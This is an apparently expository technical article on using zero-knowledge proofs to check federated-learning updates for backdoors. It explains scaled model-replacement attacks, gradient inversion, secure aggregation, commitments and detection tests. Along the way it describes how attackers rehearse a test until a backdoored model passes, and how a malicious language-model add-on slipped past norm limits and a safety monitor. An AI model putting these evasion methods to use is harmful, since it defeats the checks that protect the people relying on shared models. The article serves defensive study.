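# Zero-knowledge proofs that a locally trained model is free of backdoors

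## Backdoors, federated training and zero-knowledge proofs

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might label ordinary cars correctly but label any car with a racing stripe as a bird. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss this because they contain hardly any striped cars.

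Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server an update, which is either the new weights or their difference from the old ones. The server combines the updates into the next shared model. Any client can try to insert a backdoor through its update. The obvious defence is for the server to inspect the updates, but they reveal private data, so the more careful systems hide them from the server too.

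A zero-knowledge proof might get around this. It lets one party convince another cryptographically that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. A client could keep its weights secret and prove that they passed a backdoor test, meaning an algorithm that takes a model, perhaps with some data, and returns pass or fail. Such a proof establishes only that the weights passed. It does not establish that no input in some stated region changes the model's answer, or that the client trained by the prescribed procedure. Those are separate claims with their own kinds of proof, and they are easy to confuse.

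### One round, and how one client can hijack it

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its usual procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random subset of clients. Each client runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own data and returns the updated weights. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

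Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with two weights. Nine are honest, and their updates point in different directions and sum to (1, −2). The tenth has trained a backdoored model that differs from the shared one by (3, 4). If it sends that difference unchanged, the ten updates sum to (4, 2) and the shared model moves by (0.4, 0.2), which leaves little of the backdoor. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends (30, 40), the sum is (31, 38) and the shared model moves by (3.1, 3.8), which makes it nearly identical to the backdoored model.

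Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. In their version, the server adds up the differences and multiplies the sum by η/n, where n is the total number of participants and η is the server's learning rate. The attacker therefore scales its difference by n/η. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out. An attacker who knows neither n nor η can increase the scaling factor each round and check whether the backdoor works.

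The attack was tested on an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of them active in each round, and a scaling factor of 100. A single malicious client, active in one round, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images, though the effect then faded gradually. Poisoning the training data without scaling did not plant a backdoor in one round. The success rate was measured on rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out pictures, so it describes a narrow trigger. The attack also worked on text. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, it reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight compromised participants, while data poisoning needed 400.

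### Why the server cannot simply look

An update of (30, 40) would stand out among nine small ones if the server could inspect individual updates. But this could expose users' private data. At the beginning of federated learning research, McMahan and colleagues noted that for some simple language models, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words a user has typed.

Gradients can leak images just as directly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts from a known identity for networks whose first layer connects every input to every unit, where each unit outputs zero unless its incoming signal is positive. If only one training example activates a given unit, the gradient for that unit's weights is the example multiplied by some number c, and the gradient for its bias is c, so dividing the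 first by the second recovers the example. For instance, if the input is (0.2, 0.9) and c = −3, the server receives (−0.6, −2.7) and −3, and dividing gives (0.2, 0.9). The paper's new step is to subtract the recovered example's contribution from the gradient. This often leaves other units with a single example each, so the process can be repeated.

A server that only observed updates recovered about 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet pictures in this way, but only 17.5% of a batch of 256 and under 2% of a batch of 128 handwritten digits. A server that tampered with the model it sent out recovered over 90% at batch sizes of several hundred. The passive attack assumes freshly initialised weights, and both attacks assume a single gradient step, whereas clients usually take many. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave the case of multiple steps to future work, so these results do not show that every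 deployed system is vulnerable. The problem is not limited to one older architecture, however. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) examines the same kind of attack against vision transformers that clients fine-tune together through small add-on matrices. It therefore seems risky to assume that updates are harmless.

The standard answer is secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server the sum of the updates but no single update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, build it from random masks that cancel. Let clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 4 and 5, and let all arithmetic wrap around at 100. A and B agree in private on the random number 20, A and C on 50, B and C on 35. In each pair the client earlier in the alphabet adds the number and the other subtracts it:

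- A sends 3 + 20 + 50 = 73.
- B sends 4 − 20 + 35 = 19.
- C sends 5 − 50 − 35 = −80, which wraps around to 20.

The server adds 73, 19 and 20, gets 112, and wraps it to 12, the true sum. Each message on its own looks like a random number. In practice the values are vectors with millions of entries. In the protocol as *DisAgg* (2026) describes it, each pair of clients agrees on a short key, from which both generate the same long mask.

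When a client such as a phone drops out, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough remaining clients can rebuild the missing masks. With only this recovery step, a server could remove a client's masks by falsely claiming it was offline. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second mask for each client. Honest clients will help remove either the shared masks or the second mask, but never both.

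All this protects clients from the server but does not protect the server from malicious clients. Suppose C is malicious and enters 40 instead of 5. It now sends 55, the server sees 73, 19 and 55, and the sum is 47. Nothing in the three messages points to C. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that with secure aggregation the server can detect neither that a malicious model went into the sum nor who sent it. A client can even turn the whole sum into noise by using masks that fail to cancel, because the original protocol guarantees privacy but not correctness, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues stress in *RoFL* (2021).

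Some alternatives need no proof from the client about its weights. One is to split the work between two or more servers that promise not to collude, but *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) observes that real deployments have consistently used a single server. Another is to run the inspection inside a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a computation and signs evidence of which code it ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for running a language model with 8 billion parameters. However, this approach requires trust in the chip's maker, and the designs now used on servers are not meant to withstand someone with physical access. In federated learning, either the curious server or the suspect client would have that access.

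Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, propose moving the inspection to the clients. Each client checks its own update, then proves to the server that it ran the check correctly and that the update passed.

### A statement small enough to follow

Scaled updates are long, so length is a natural check. Suppose each client must prove that its committed vector has squared length at most 25. This is true for a client with the update (2, 4), since 4 + 16 = 20, but false for the attacker's update (30, 40), which has squared length 2,500.

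The client is the prover and the server is the verifier. The server holds a commitment, a short value that prevents the client from changing the hidden vector later. The witness is the secret data that makes the statement true, here the vector (2, 4) and the randomness used in the commitment.

Before proving anything, the client must express the statement as a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications over a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, wrapping around at a prime p. A circuit can square and add directly, but it has no built-in comparison for checking that a value is at most 25. The usual method is to show that the gap, 25 − 20 = 5, is a small non-negative number by writing it in binary, as 4 + 1. The client adds five bits to its witness. The circuit checks that each bit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the bits, weighted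 by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the gap. For the scaled update, the gap is −2,475, which wraps around to p − 2,475, and no five bits can add up to that if p is large.

Wrapping around also helps a client cheat. With p = 101, the vector (10, 1) has squared length 101, which the circuit computes as 0, well under the limit. The circuit must therefore also restrict every entry to a small range, which takes more bits. Real protocols do this for each weight. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), a client submits one commitment for every parameter of its normalised update and one more for the update's original length, with range proofs, which show that a committed number lies in a given interval.

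### Pedersen commitments

Those commitments are of a type named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, and so are the ones in most of the work on proofs about federated updates. The scheme needs a group with a prime number q of elements and two public elements of it, g and h. To commit to a number m, the client draws a random r and publishes

C(m, r) = gᵐhʳ.

A small example uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 2, h = 3 and q = 11. Committing to 2 with r = 5 gives 2² · 3⁵ = 972, which leaves a remainder of 6. Committing to 4 with r = 3 gives 2⁴ · 3³ = 432, which leaves a remainder of 18.

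The server cannot learn the committed value from the commitment 6, because every value from 0 to 10 gives 6 for some r. For example, 0 gives 6 with r = 8, since 3⁸ = 6,561 leaves a remainder of 6. Cryptographers call this property hiding. If the client could find these alternatives, however, it could commit to 2 and later insist on 0. In this toy group it can, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, so h is a known power of g. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows an efficient way to find that power, which prevents the client from changing its committed value. This property is called binding.

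Multiplying two commitments adds their contents:

C(m, r) · C(m′, r′) = C(m + m′, r + r′).

In the example, 6 · 18 = 108 leaves a remainder of 16, and a commitment to 2 + 4 = 6 with r = 5 + 3 = 8 is also 16. This property suits federated learning because the server can multiply all the clients' commitments without opening any, and the product is a commitment to the sum of their updates. The server can then check the sum that secure aggregation delivers against this commitment. One commitment can also cover a whole vector by using a separate public element for each entry. The commitment is then G₁ raised to the first entry, times G₂ raised to the second, and so on, times hʳ.

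### Interactive and non-interactive proofs

The simplest proof about a commitment shows that the client knows the values m and r inside it. Suppose the commitment is C = 6, with m = 2 and r = 5. The client draws two random numbers, a = 9 and b = 4, and sends A = gᵃhᵇ, which has remainder 3. The server answers with a random challenge, say e = 3. The client replies with y = a + em and z = b + er, which are 4 and 8 modulo 11. The server checks that gʸhᶻ equals A · Cᵉ, and both have remainder 4. The random a and b mask m and r in the replies, so the server learns neither m nor r.

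A client that does not know the contents can guess the challenge and calculate backwards to an A that works for it. The guess has a one in eleven chance of being right, and practically no chance in a group of realistic size. The server is convinced because it chose e after A arrived. An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, because anyone can forge a record of one by picking e, y and z first and computing a matching A.

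The client can make the proof non-interactive with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the server's challenge with a hash of the commitment and A. The client cannot fit A to a known challenge, because any change to A changes the challenge unpredictably. The resulting proof is a single string that anyone can check at any time without contacting the client. In Ma and colleagues' protocol, the hash also includes the public parameters of the training round and the client's identity, so that nobody can reuse an old proof or submit another client's.

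The usual choice for proving whole circuits is a zk-SNARK, a non-interactive proof that is short and quick to check. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as three algorithms and has a trusted authority run the first, key generation, which takes the circuit and produces a proving key and a verification key. The prover runs the second on the proving key, the public input and the witness to produce the proof. The verifier runs the third on the verification key, the public input and the proof, and it outputs accept or reject.

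A zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement from an honest prover. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

### What a length proof buys

Working systems already prove the toy statement at full scale. In *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), each client makes a Pedersen commitment to its update and proves that the update's norm is within a bound. Lycklama and colleagues built a similar system on top of secure aggregation and also measured how much protection the bound gives.

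Without a limit on update length, one malicious client planted a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update by a factor of 30 in a digit-recognition task and 100 in an image task. Limiting the length to 4 in the first task and 5 in the second (squared length 25, as in the toy statement) prevented the backdoors, even against three attacks designed with the limit in mind. A limit that is too low slows honest learning, and one that is too high lets the attack back in, so the recommended limit is 1.5 times the median length that clients report.

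With that rule in force, they let one malicious client take part in every round. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 10% when it targeted a common kind of input. When it targeted a rare kind, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker wanted the model to label as trucks, the success rate reached 50% after 500 rounds. A comparable backdoor in the digit task reached that rate after only 75 rounds. Few phones in a large deployment would be picked that often, which counts in the bound's favour. But the slow attack also worked, if less well, when the client trained on mislabelled pictures and otherwise followed the protocol. Its updates were short, so any proof it sent about their length would have been true.

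## Stating the claim: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A short update can still carry a slow backdoor, so the server needs the client to prove more than a limit on the update's length. An obvious candidate is the statement that the client's model passed a backdoor test. How useful this proof is depends on the statement's exact wording, because the guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof apply only to the statement as written, even if the server meant something else.

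### The relation

ZKProof (2018), a standardisation effort, describes such statements with a relation, a rule for deciding whether a secret witness fits a public instance. The instance is a true statement if at least one witness fits it. For a backdoor test, the instance has five parts:

- c, the commitment to the client's weights
- T, the backdoor test, taken here as a procedure that gives a model a score
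- τ, the score a model needs in order to pass
- D, the test data
- t, the number of the training round

The witness is the pair (w, r), where w stands for the weights and r for the randomness in the commitment. It fits the instance if

c = C(w, r) and T(w, D) ≥ τ.

The round number appears in neither condition, but is included to stop a client from resubmitting an old proof. If clients submit differences instead of whole models, it also determines which shared model the circuit must add to the difference before running the test. If the test data are private, a commitment to them replaces D, and the data become part of the witness.

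Published protocols use variants of this. Nguyen and Thai define a function that returns the commitment if the model passes and an error symbol if it fails. The client proves that it got the commitment, so the server learns only that the model passed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a company that trains a language model and an auditor who checks it. The instance contains the model's architecture, a scoring rule, the test sequences, the commitment and a claimed score v. The witness contains the weights and all the intermediate results of running the model. The auditor then checks that v lies in an agreed range, so the auditor, unlike Nguyen and Thai's server, also learns the score.

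### Completeness, and the clean model that fails

Completeness guarantees that an honest client can get a true statement accepted, in Nguyen and Thai's definition with probability 1.

This does not help an honest client whose clean model scores below τ. The client cannot honestly prove the statement "my committed weights passed", because it is false. A test's false alarm rate is the share of clean models it rejects. At a rate of 5%, about five out of 100 honest clients in each round have a good update that they cannot get accepted.

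They may well be the same five each time. A hospital that treats a rare disease will train a model that differs from everyone else's, and a test for unusual models could reject it in every round. The shared model would then never learn from the data it most lacks. The hospital could retrain with slightly different settings until it passes, but a server that allows honest clients to do this must also allow attackers to do it, since it cannot tell them apart.

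### Soundness, and why the client must know the witness

Soundness means that the server accepts a false statement with probability at most ε, called the soundness error. *Zero-Knowledge (ZK)* calls a system an argument, not a proof, if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Most systems in this field are arguments, though people call them proofs.

With Pedersen commitments, this definition is too weak to be useful. In the small example from the previous section, the client committed to 2 with r = 5 and got the commitment 6. Suppose that only the value 0 passes the test. The statement is then that some witness (w, r) has w = 0 and gives the commitment 6, which is true because 0 with r = 8 also gives 6. The same holds for any Pedersen commitment and any value, so as long as a passing model exists, the statement is true for every commitment and there are no false statements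 for soundness to restrict.

The server needs knowledge soundness, which means any client that convinces the server must know a valid witness. Cryptographers define "know" using an extractor, an algorithm that can run the client's program, rewind it and run it again. If the client convinces the server with probability above a small error bound, the extractor must be able to output a witness.

The short proof in the previous section shows how this works. The client sent A = 3, received the challenge 3 and replied with y = 4 and z = 8. The extractor rewinds the client to the moment after it sent A and gives it the challenge 5 instead. The client now replies with y = 8 and z = 7. The y replies differ by 4 and the challenges differ by 2, so the committed value is 4/2 = 2. The z replies differ by −1, which is 10 modulo 11, so r = 10/2 = 5. If an extractor can recover the witness from a program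 this way, the program must, in any useful sense, have had it. A real server cannot rewind the client, so the client's secret stays safe.

Because the commitment is binding, the client cannot know two ways of opening it, so the weights that the extractor finds are the weights the client committed to. An accepted proof therefore means that those weights passed the test, except with a small probability ε.

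None of this guarantees that the model is free of backdoors. Nguyen and Thai acknowledge that the proof is not itself a defence and that its value depends on the test. Yet in their soundness argument they conclude that the server accepts a backdoored model with probability at most ε. That conclusion requires a theorem that any model that passes their test has no backdoor, which is much harder to believe than the cryptography. Liang and colleagues are more careful, and warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee about a model's safety.

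### How often a backdoored model gets through

The two kinds of error combine simply. Let β be the test's miss rate, the share of backdoored models that it passes. The server can accept a backdoored model in two ways. The model may pass the test, which has probability β. Or it may fail, with probability 1 − β, and the client may then get a false proof accepted, with probability at most ε. Therefore

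Pr[accept | backdoored] ≤ β + (1 − β)ε ≤ β + ε.

If the test has a miss rate of 14% and the proof has a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), the bound is 14% plus about one ten-billionth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the bound comes from the miss rate, so a better test could lower it far more than better cryptography could.

An attacker can also try more than once, in later rounds or through other clients it controls. If ten attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%, so at least one backdoored model gets through with probability 78%. Halving the miss rate to 7% only lowers this to 52%. To keep it below 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.1%.

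The cryptographic error grows with repeated attempts too. In a non-interactive proof, the client can make those attempts in private, changing its first message until the hash gives a favourable challenge. A billion tries, roughly 2³⁰, raise an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ to about 2⁻¹⁰, or one in a thousand. Designers of non-interactive systems therefore aim for much smaller errors. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their system, so a billion tries would have no realistic chance of success.

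### An attacker who takes the test at home

The 78% figure assumes that each attempt independently has a 14% chance of passing, and there is little reason to believe that. Researchers measure miss rates by training a collection of backdoored models and counting how many pass the test. Suppose a test catches every backdoor triggered by a visible patch and misses every backdoor triggered by a faint pattern, and 14% of the collection uses faint patterns. The miss rate is 14%, but an attacker who uses patches will fail all ten times, and one who uses faint patterns will succeed on the first attempt.

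If the test and its data are public, the attacker can train a backdoored model, run the test before submitting anything, and start again if the model fails. At a 14% miss rate, this takes about seven models on average. The server receives only the model that passed, with a valid proof, and accepts it with probability 1. A more capable attacker would add the test's score to its training objective, so that gradient descent optimizes the backdoored model to pass.

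The bound β + ε still holds in this case, but only if β is the miss rate on the models attackers choose to submit. An experiment on a fixed collection of models does not measure this rate.

Liang and colleagues have the auditor reveal the test sequences only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so an attacker can't rehearse on those exact sequences but can still rehearse on similar ones. If the test catches backdoors about equally reliably across random samples of ordinary data, rehearsing on similar sequences will work nearly as well as it would on the exact ones.

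### What the answers reveal

A proof is zero knowledge if an efficient algorithm, called a simulator, can take the instance without the witness and produce records that nobody can efficiently distinguish from records of real proofs. The server therefore learns nothing from a real proof that it could not have worked out by running the simulator itself.

For the short proof about the commitment 6, a simulator can use the forgery from the previous section. It picks e = 2, y = 1 and z = 1 and solves for A. The server's check requires gʸhᶻ = A · Cᵉ, which becomes 6 = A · 36. A = 4 satisfies it because 4 · 36 = 144 leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 23. The simulator has thus produced a record, (4, 2, 1, 1), that passes the check, without access to the contents of the commitment. This works if the server picks its challenges at random, as the protocol prescribes.

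But the simulator receives the instance, so zero knowledge does not protect anything in it. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the instance includes the score. One use they suggest is letting the auditor submit a single text and see the model's loss on it, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. An unusually low loss is a standard sign that the text was in the training data. An auditor checking whether a company trained on a protected book wants this information. In federated learning, however, a curious server could submit a guess at a user's private message and learn from the loss that the guess was probably right, even if the zero-knowledge proof is flawless.

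Even if each proof hides the model's score, a server that may request several proofs about the same update with different thresholds can closely estimate it. Suppose the score is 0.8. The client can prove that the score reaches 0.5, and then 0.75, but it cannot prove 0.875, so the server learns that the score lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Ten such requests locate the score to within 0.001. If the server also chooses the test data, it can estimate the loss on one private message in the same way.

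A fixed test with one answer per update limits what the server can learn about a client's data. A pass or fail answer carries at most one bit of information, and if 99% of clients pass, it carries only 0.08 bits on average. This information adds up over many rounds, and a client that fails every time reveals that its data are unusual. But fixing the test in advance also lets an attacker practise passing it. Fresh data chosen by the server would make the test harder to cheat, but would also let the server probe individual clients. The proof system alone doesn't seem able to resolve this trade-off. Somebody has to decide who chooses the data and how often, and both the server and the clients have to trust the arrangement.

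### The missing witness

Ideally, the client would skip the test and prove directly that its model has no backdoor. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) defines this precisely for images. A trigger is a small patch that the attacker stamps on every image at the same position. Its success rate is the share of images in a chosen test set that the model assigns to the attacker's label once stamped. A model is free of backdoors at rate θ if no patch of a given size has a success rate of θ or more.

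Suppose a model classifies greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and a backdoor trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. Anyone who knows a trigger can prove that one exists. The witness consists of the patch's nine brightness values, its position and the target label, and checking it takes one run of the model per test image.

To prove that no trigger exists, the client has to rule out every patch. There are 256⁹ possible patches at each of 676 positions, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ in all. Trying them all on 10,000 test images would take about a trillion years at a billion model runs per second. The client has no obvious shorter witness to offer, because a list of images that withstand one patch doesn't show that they withstand another.

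In federated learning, the only party that could easily settle whether an update has a backdoor is the attacker, who does not want to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that its planter can prove exists by presenting a secret input vector. The verifier checks that the model gives nearly the same output on that vector as on a vector of zeros. Nobody else can efficiently produce such a proof, even with the full model. With zero-knowledge proofs, the planter can repeat the demonstration without revealing the vector. The paper suggests this as a way to show who trained a model.

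Under Pham and Sun's definition, "a trigger exists" is an NP statement, meaning that if it is true, it has a short witness that is quick to check. Its negation, "no trigger exists", is a co-NP statement. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) notes that no comparable short certificates are known for co-NP statements.

The problem gets harder if a trigger has to work on every input in some region instead of a finite test set. The patch is then no longer a complete witness, because checking even one patch means showing that it works on every input in the region. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether such a trigger exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above the problem of certifying that small input changes are harmless. The proof covers triggers built from a finite set of values, in networks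 whose units output zero unless their input is positive. Therefore, no complete backdoor detector can work with only a modest number of calls to a robustness checker, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are the same.

Wurm's result concerns the worst case, and Wurm notes that many individual instances may still be easy. Pham and Sun made progress on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Their method draws five random images and tries to prove that no single patch fools all five. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, it would fool five random images with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the method could clear at most 41% of such groups. If the share it clears is clearly higher, such a trigger very probably does not exist. In one network, 95 groups were enough to rule out triggers for the label 0, and the hardest label took 188.

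The conclusion is statistical, and the method may also return "unknown". It verified most of the clean networks, but in some supposedly clean networks it found working triggers that nobody had planted, with fairly high success rates. So "no trigger exists" may be false for an honest client's model, in which case no sound proof system could let the client prove it.

### Provable in principle

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) showed that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming that secure encryption exists. Under the same assumption, *Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990) extended this to every statement that has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir showed that a very large class of statements has interactive proofs, including all of co-NP. "No trigger exists" is a co-NP statement,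 so under that assumption it has a zero-knowledge proof that a server with modest computing power can check.

Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which a client does not have. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, put the prover's time in the original protocols at 2 to a power that grows at least in proportion to S log S, where S is the memory the underlying computation uses. For 1,000 bits of memory, S log S is about 10,000.

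Newer protocols are far more efficient. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover's time is polynomial in T, the time it takes to decide the statement, and the verifier remains fast as long as T does not grow too quickly with the input. But if deciding the statement requires a trillion years of trying patches, a prover that needs even a small multiple of that time is impractical.

The theorem about NP avoids this problem because a prover who already holds a witness can be efficient. A practical scheme therefore needs a statement for which the client has a short witness, and whose truth still gives the server some information about backdoors.

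### Three claims a client can prove

One option is to replace the search over all triggers with a single run of a particular test T. This gives the relation at the start of this section, that the committed weights scored at least τ on T with data D. The witness consists of the weights and the intermediate results of the run, which an honest client has after running the test once. However, some backdoored models also satisfy this relation, at a rate given by the test's miss rate.

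Another is to keep the words "for every input" but apply them to a region small enough to handle. In the form that Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use, the claim about a given input x₀ is:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < δ, the model gives x the same label as x₀.

A proof of this is a robustness certificate. The region still contains too many inputs to test one by one, but the client can calculate upper and lower limits on each layer's outputs across all of them. If the limits at the last layer rule out every other label, the claim is true, and the limits serve as the witness. The limits cover every input in the region, so there is no miss rate inside it. However, the method can fail to prove a true claim when the limits are too loose, and a trigger that replaces a few pixels outright will often take the image out of the region.

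The client can also make a claim about where the weights came from. Let w₀ be the shared model at the start of the round, d the client's committed training data and s the random choices made during training. The claim is that

w = Train(w₀, d, s),

where Train is the procedure that the server prescribed. This is a proof of training, and its witness is the data and the record of every training step, which the client has if it really did the work. It rules out an attacker who edits the weights by hand or multiplies the update by 100. It places no condition on how the model behaves, and a client that feeds mislabelled pictures into the prescribed procedure can prove the claim as easily as anyone else.

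## Choosing a backdoor test that a client can prove

The test T almost entirely determines how many backdoored models get through, so the server needs a good one, but the client can only use a T that fits into a circuit it can prove with a tolerable amount of computation. Researchers have proposed five broad types of test. Those that are easier to prove generally have less to do with triggers.

| Test | A model passes if | Data needed | Can one client run it alone? | Work inside the circuit |
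|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, rank or sparsity | its update is short, simple in structure or changes few weights | none | yes | squares, sums, range checks |
| Distance from other updates | its update resembles the others | other clients' updates, or a reference | only if the server publishes a reference | squared differences, comparisons |
| Held-out accuracy | it labels enough examples correctly | labelled examples | yes | one run of the model per example |
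| Trigger reconstruction | no label has an unusually small trigger | clean examples | yes | thousands of gradient steps |
| Weights or activations | its internal statistics look like those of clean models | clean models or clean examples | yes, given a reference | sums and products, sometimes runs of the model |

### Norm, rank and sparsity

A norm test limits the size of the update Δ. The limit can apply to the length, as in the toy statement about squared length 25, or to the largest single entry:

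‖Δ‖₂ = √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) ≤ B, or ‖Δ‖∞ = max |Δᵢ| ≤ B.

This test has no false alarms in the usual sense, because an honest client whose update is too long can shrink it until it passes. Lycklama and colleagues assume that honest clients do this, although shrinking updates slows learning.

A norm limit stops scaled updates but does little against other attacks. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks and defences under the same conditions, with 10% of clients malicious. In one image task, the malicious clients all sent scaled updates in a single round. The backdoor then worked on 99.4% of triggered images without a defence and on none with a norm limit. In another run, they sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds. The limit only lowered the success rate from 58.2% to 48.9%, and against one attack that optimised its trigger, the rate was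 100% with or without the limit. Ma and colleagues call norm limits a pragmatic first line of defence, which seems about right.

Limits on rank and sparsity restrict an update's structure. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs for all three kinds of limit. The prover fine-tunes a trusted base model, keeps the result secret, and proves that it differs from the base only in a permitted way. In federated learning, the shared model would be the base.

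A matrix has rank at most r if it is a sum of r products of a column and a row. Low-rank updates are common because they are cheap. A rank-8 change to a 768 × 768 matrix takes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. To prove the rank, the client turns the matrix into a polynomial. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) is the column (1, 3) times the row (1, 2), so it has rank 1. Its polynomial factors in the same way:

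1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

The client commits to the polynomial and the factors, and the verifier picks a random point. For example, at X = 2 and Y = 3, both sides equal 49. If the rank exceeded the limit, the two sides would differ at almost every point, and the client would pass the check with probability below 2⁻²⁴³ for matrices up to 4,096 wide. Similarly, to prove sparsity, the client commits to a vector with at most k non-zero entries, then uses random weighted sums to show that the vector equals the real update.

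To prove that an update's norm is within a limit, the client takes its dot product with random vectors of +1s and −1s and proves that every result is small. If the update is Δ = (3, 4), the signs (+, +) give 3 + 4 = 7 and (+, −) give 3 − 4 = −1. In 500 trials for each type of violation, the checks rejected every update with excess rank or too many changed weights, and 498 of the updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit.

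The last figure seems inconsistent with the published formula. With 40 projections and the stated error of 0.005, the formula accepts results up to about 4.4 times the length limit. An update 1.5 times the limit has about a 0.3% chance of exceeding that threshold in any one projection, and about a 13% chance of exceeding it in at least one of the 40. The proof sketch seems to mistake an upper bound on the chance of a large projection for a lower bound. Lycklama and colleagues' range proofs don't rely on this argument.

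These trials contained no backdoors, so they show whether the proofs enforce the limits but do not yield a miss rate. Shang and colleagues say that their method constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) tested whether a malicious add-on to a language model could pass limits on norm, rank and sparsity that would admit an honest one. A malicious add-on with the same norm and rank as the honest one passed. It used directions in the model's internal state that a safety monitor could not detect.

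### Distance from other clients' updates

If most clients are honest, a malicious update may stand out from the rest. A well-known test of this kind is Krum. For L clients, of whom f are malicious, it gives each model wᵢ the score

S(wᵢ) = sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over the L − f − 2 models nearest to wᵢ.

Suppose five clients send the single numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, and f = 1. Each score then uses the two nearest neighbours. The client with 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the client with 5.0 scores 13.69 + 14.44 = 28.13.

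No client can compute its own score, because it would need everyone else's updates, which secure aggregation hides. The server can run the test instead. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the server sees all updates, runs the test, and proves to the clients that it did so correctly. This protects clients from a server that skips the test or removes clients without cause, but it gives them no privacy from the server.

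Their test has two stages. The server first computes the cosine similarity

cos(wᵢ, v) = wᵢ · v / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖v‖),

where v is either the last shared model or the client's own previous model. If any similarity falls below a threshold, the server moves to the second stage. It measures each model's distance from the last shared model, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances, and removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ.

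A circuit has no division or square root operation, so the server supplies the answers and the circuit checks them. To show that 5 is the square root of 30, rounded down, it checks that 5² ≤ 30 and 6² ≥ 30. The basic version of the test saves work by examining only the second-to-last layer, which in one network holds 7,936 of about 1.2 million weights. A backdoor confined to the other layers would not affect the result. To counter attackers who adapt to the test, Han and colleagues propose a version that uses all the weights.

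The cutoff is called the 3σ rule, and at λ = 3 it would remove about 0.13% of honest clients if distances followed a normal distribution. But λ = 0.5 gave the best results and was used from then on, in a setting where up to 40% of clients were malicious. If the first stage raises an alarm in a round with no malicious clients, λ = 0.5 would remove about 31% of the honest clients under the same assumption.

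Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022), in *zPROBE*, keep individual updates hidden and let each client prove its own distance from a public reference:

1. The server sorts the clients into random clusters and uses secure aggregation to learn each cluster's mean update.
2. For each weight k, it publishes the median λₖ of the cluster means and a tolerance θₖ, which is a multiple of their standard deviation.
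3. Each client proves that |uₖ − λₖ| < θₖ for its update u, at positions k that the server picks at random.
4. The clients that pass take part in a final secure aggregation.

The median makes the reference hard to shift. If the cluster means for one weight are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 7.0, their average is 2.24 but their median is 1.1. The median works best when most clusters contain no malicious clients, which was not the case in the main experiments. With 50 clients in seven clusters and a quarter of the clients malicious, a cluster of seven has about an 87% chance of containing at least one malicious client. The server can compensate by tightening the tolerance according to the largest share of malicious clients it expects.

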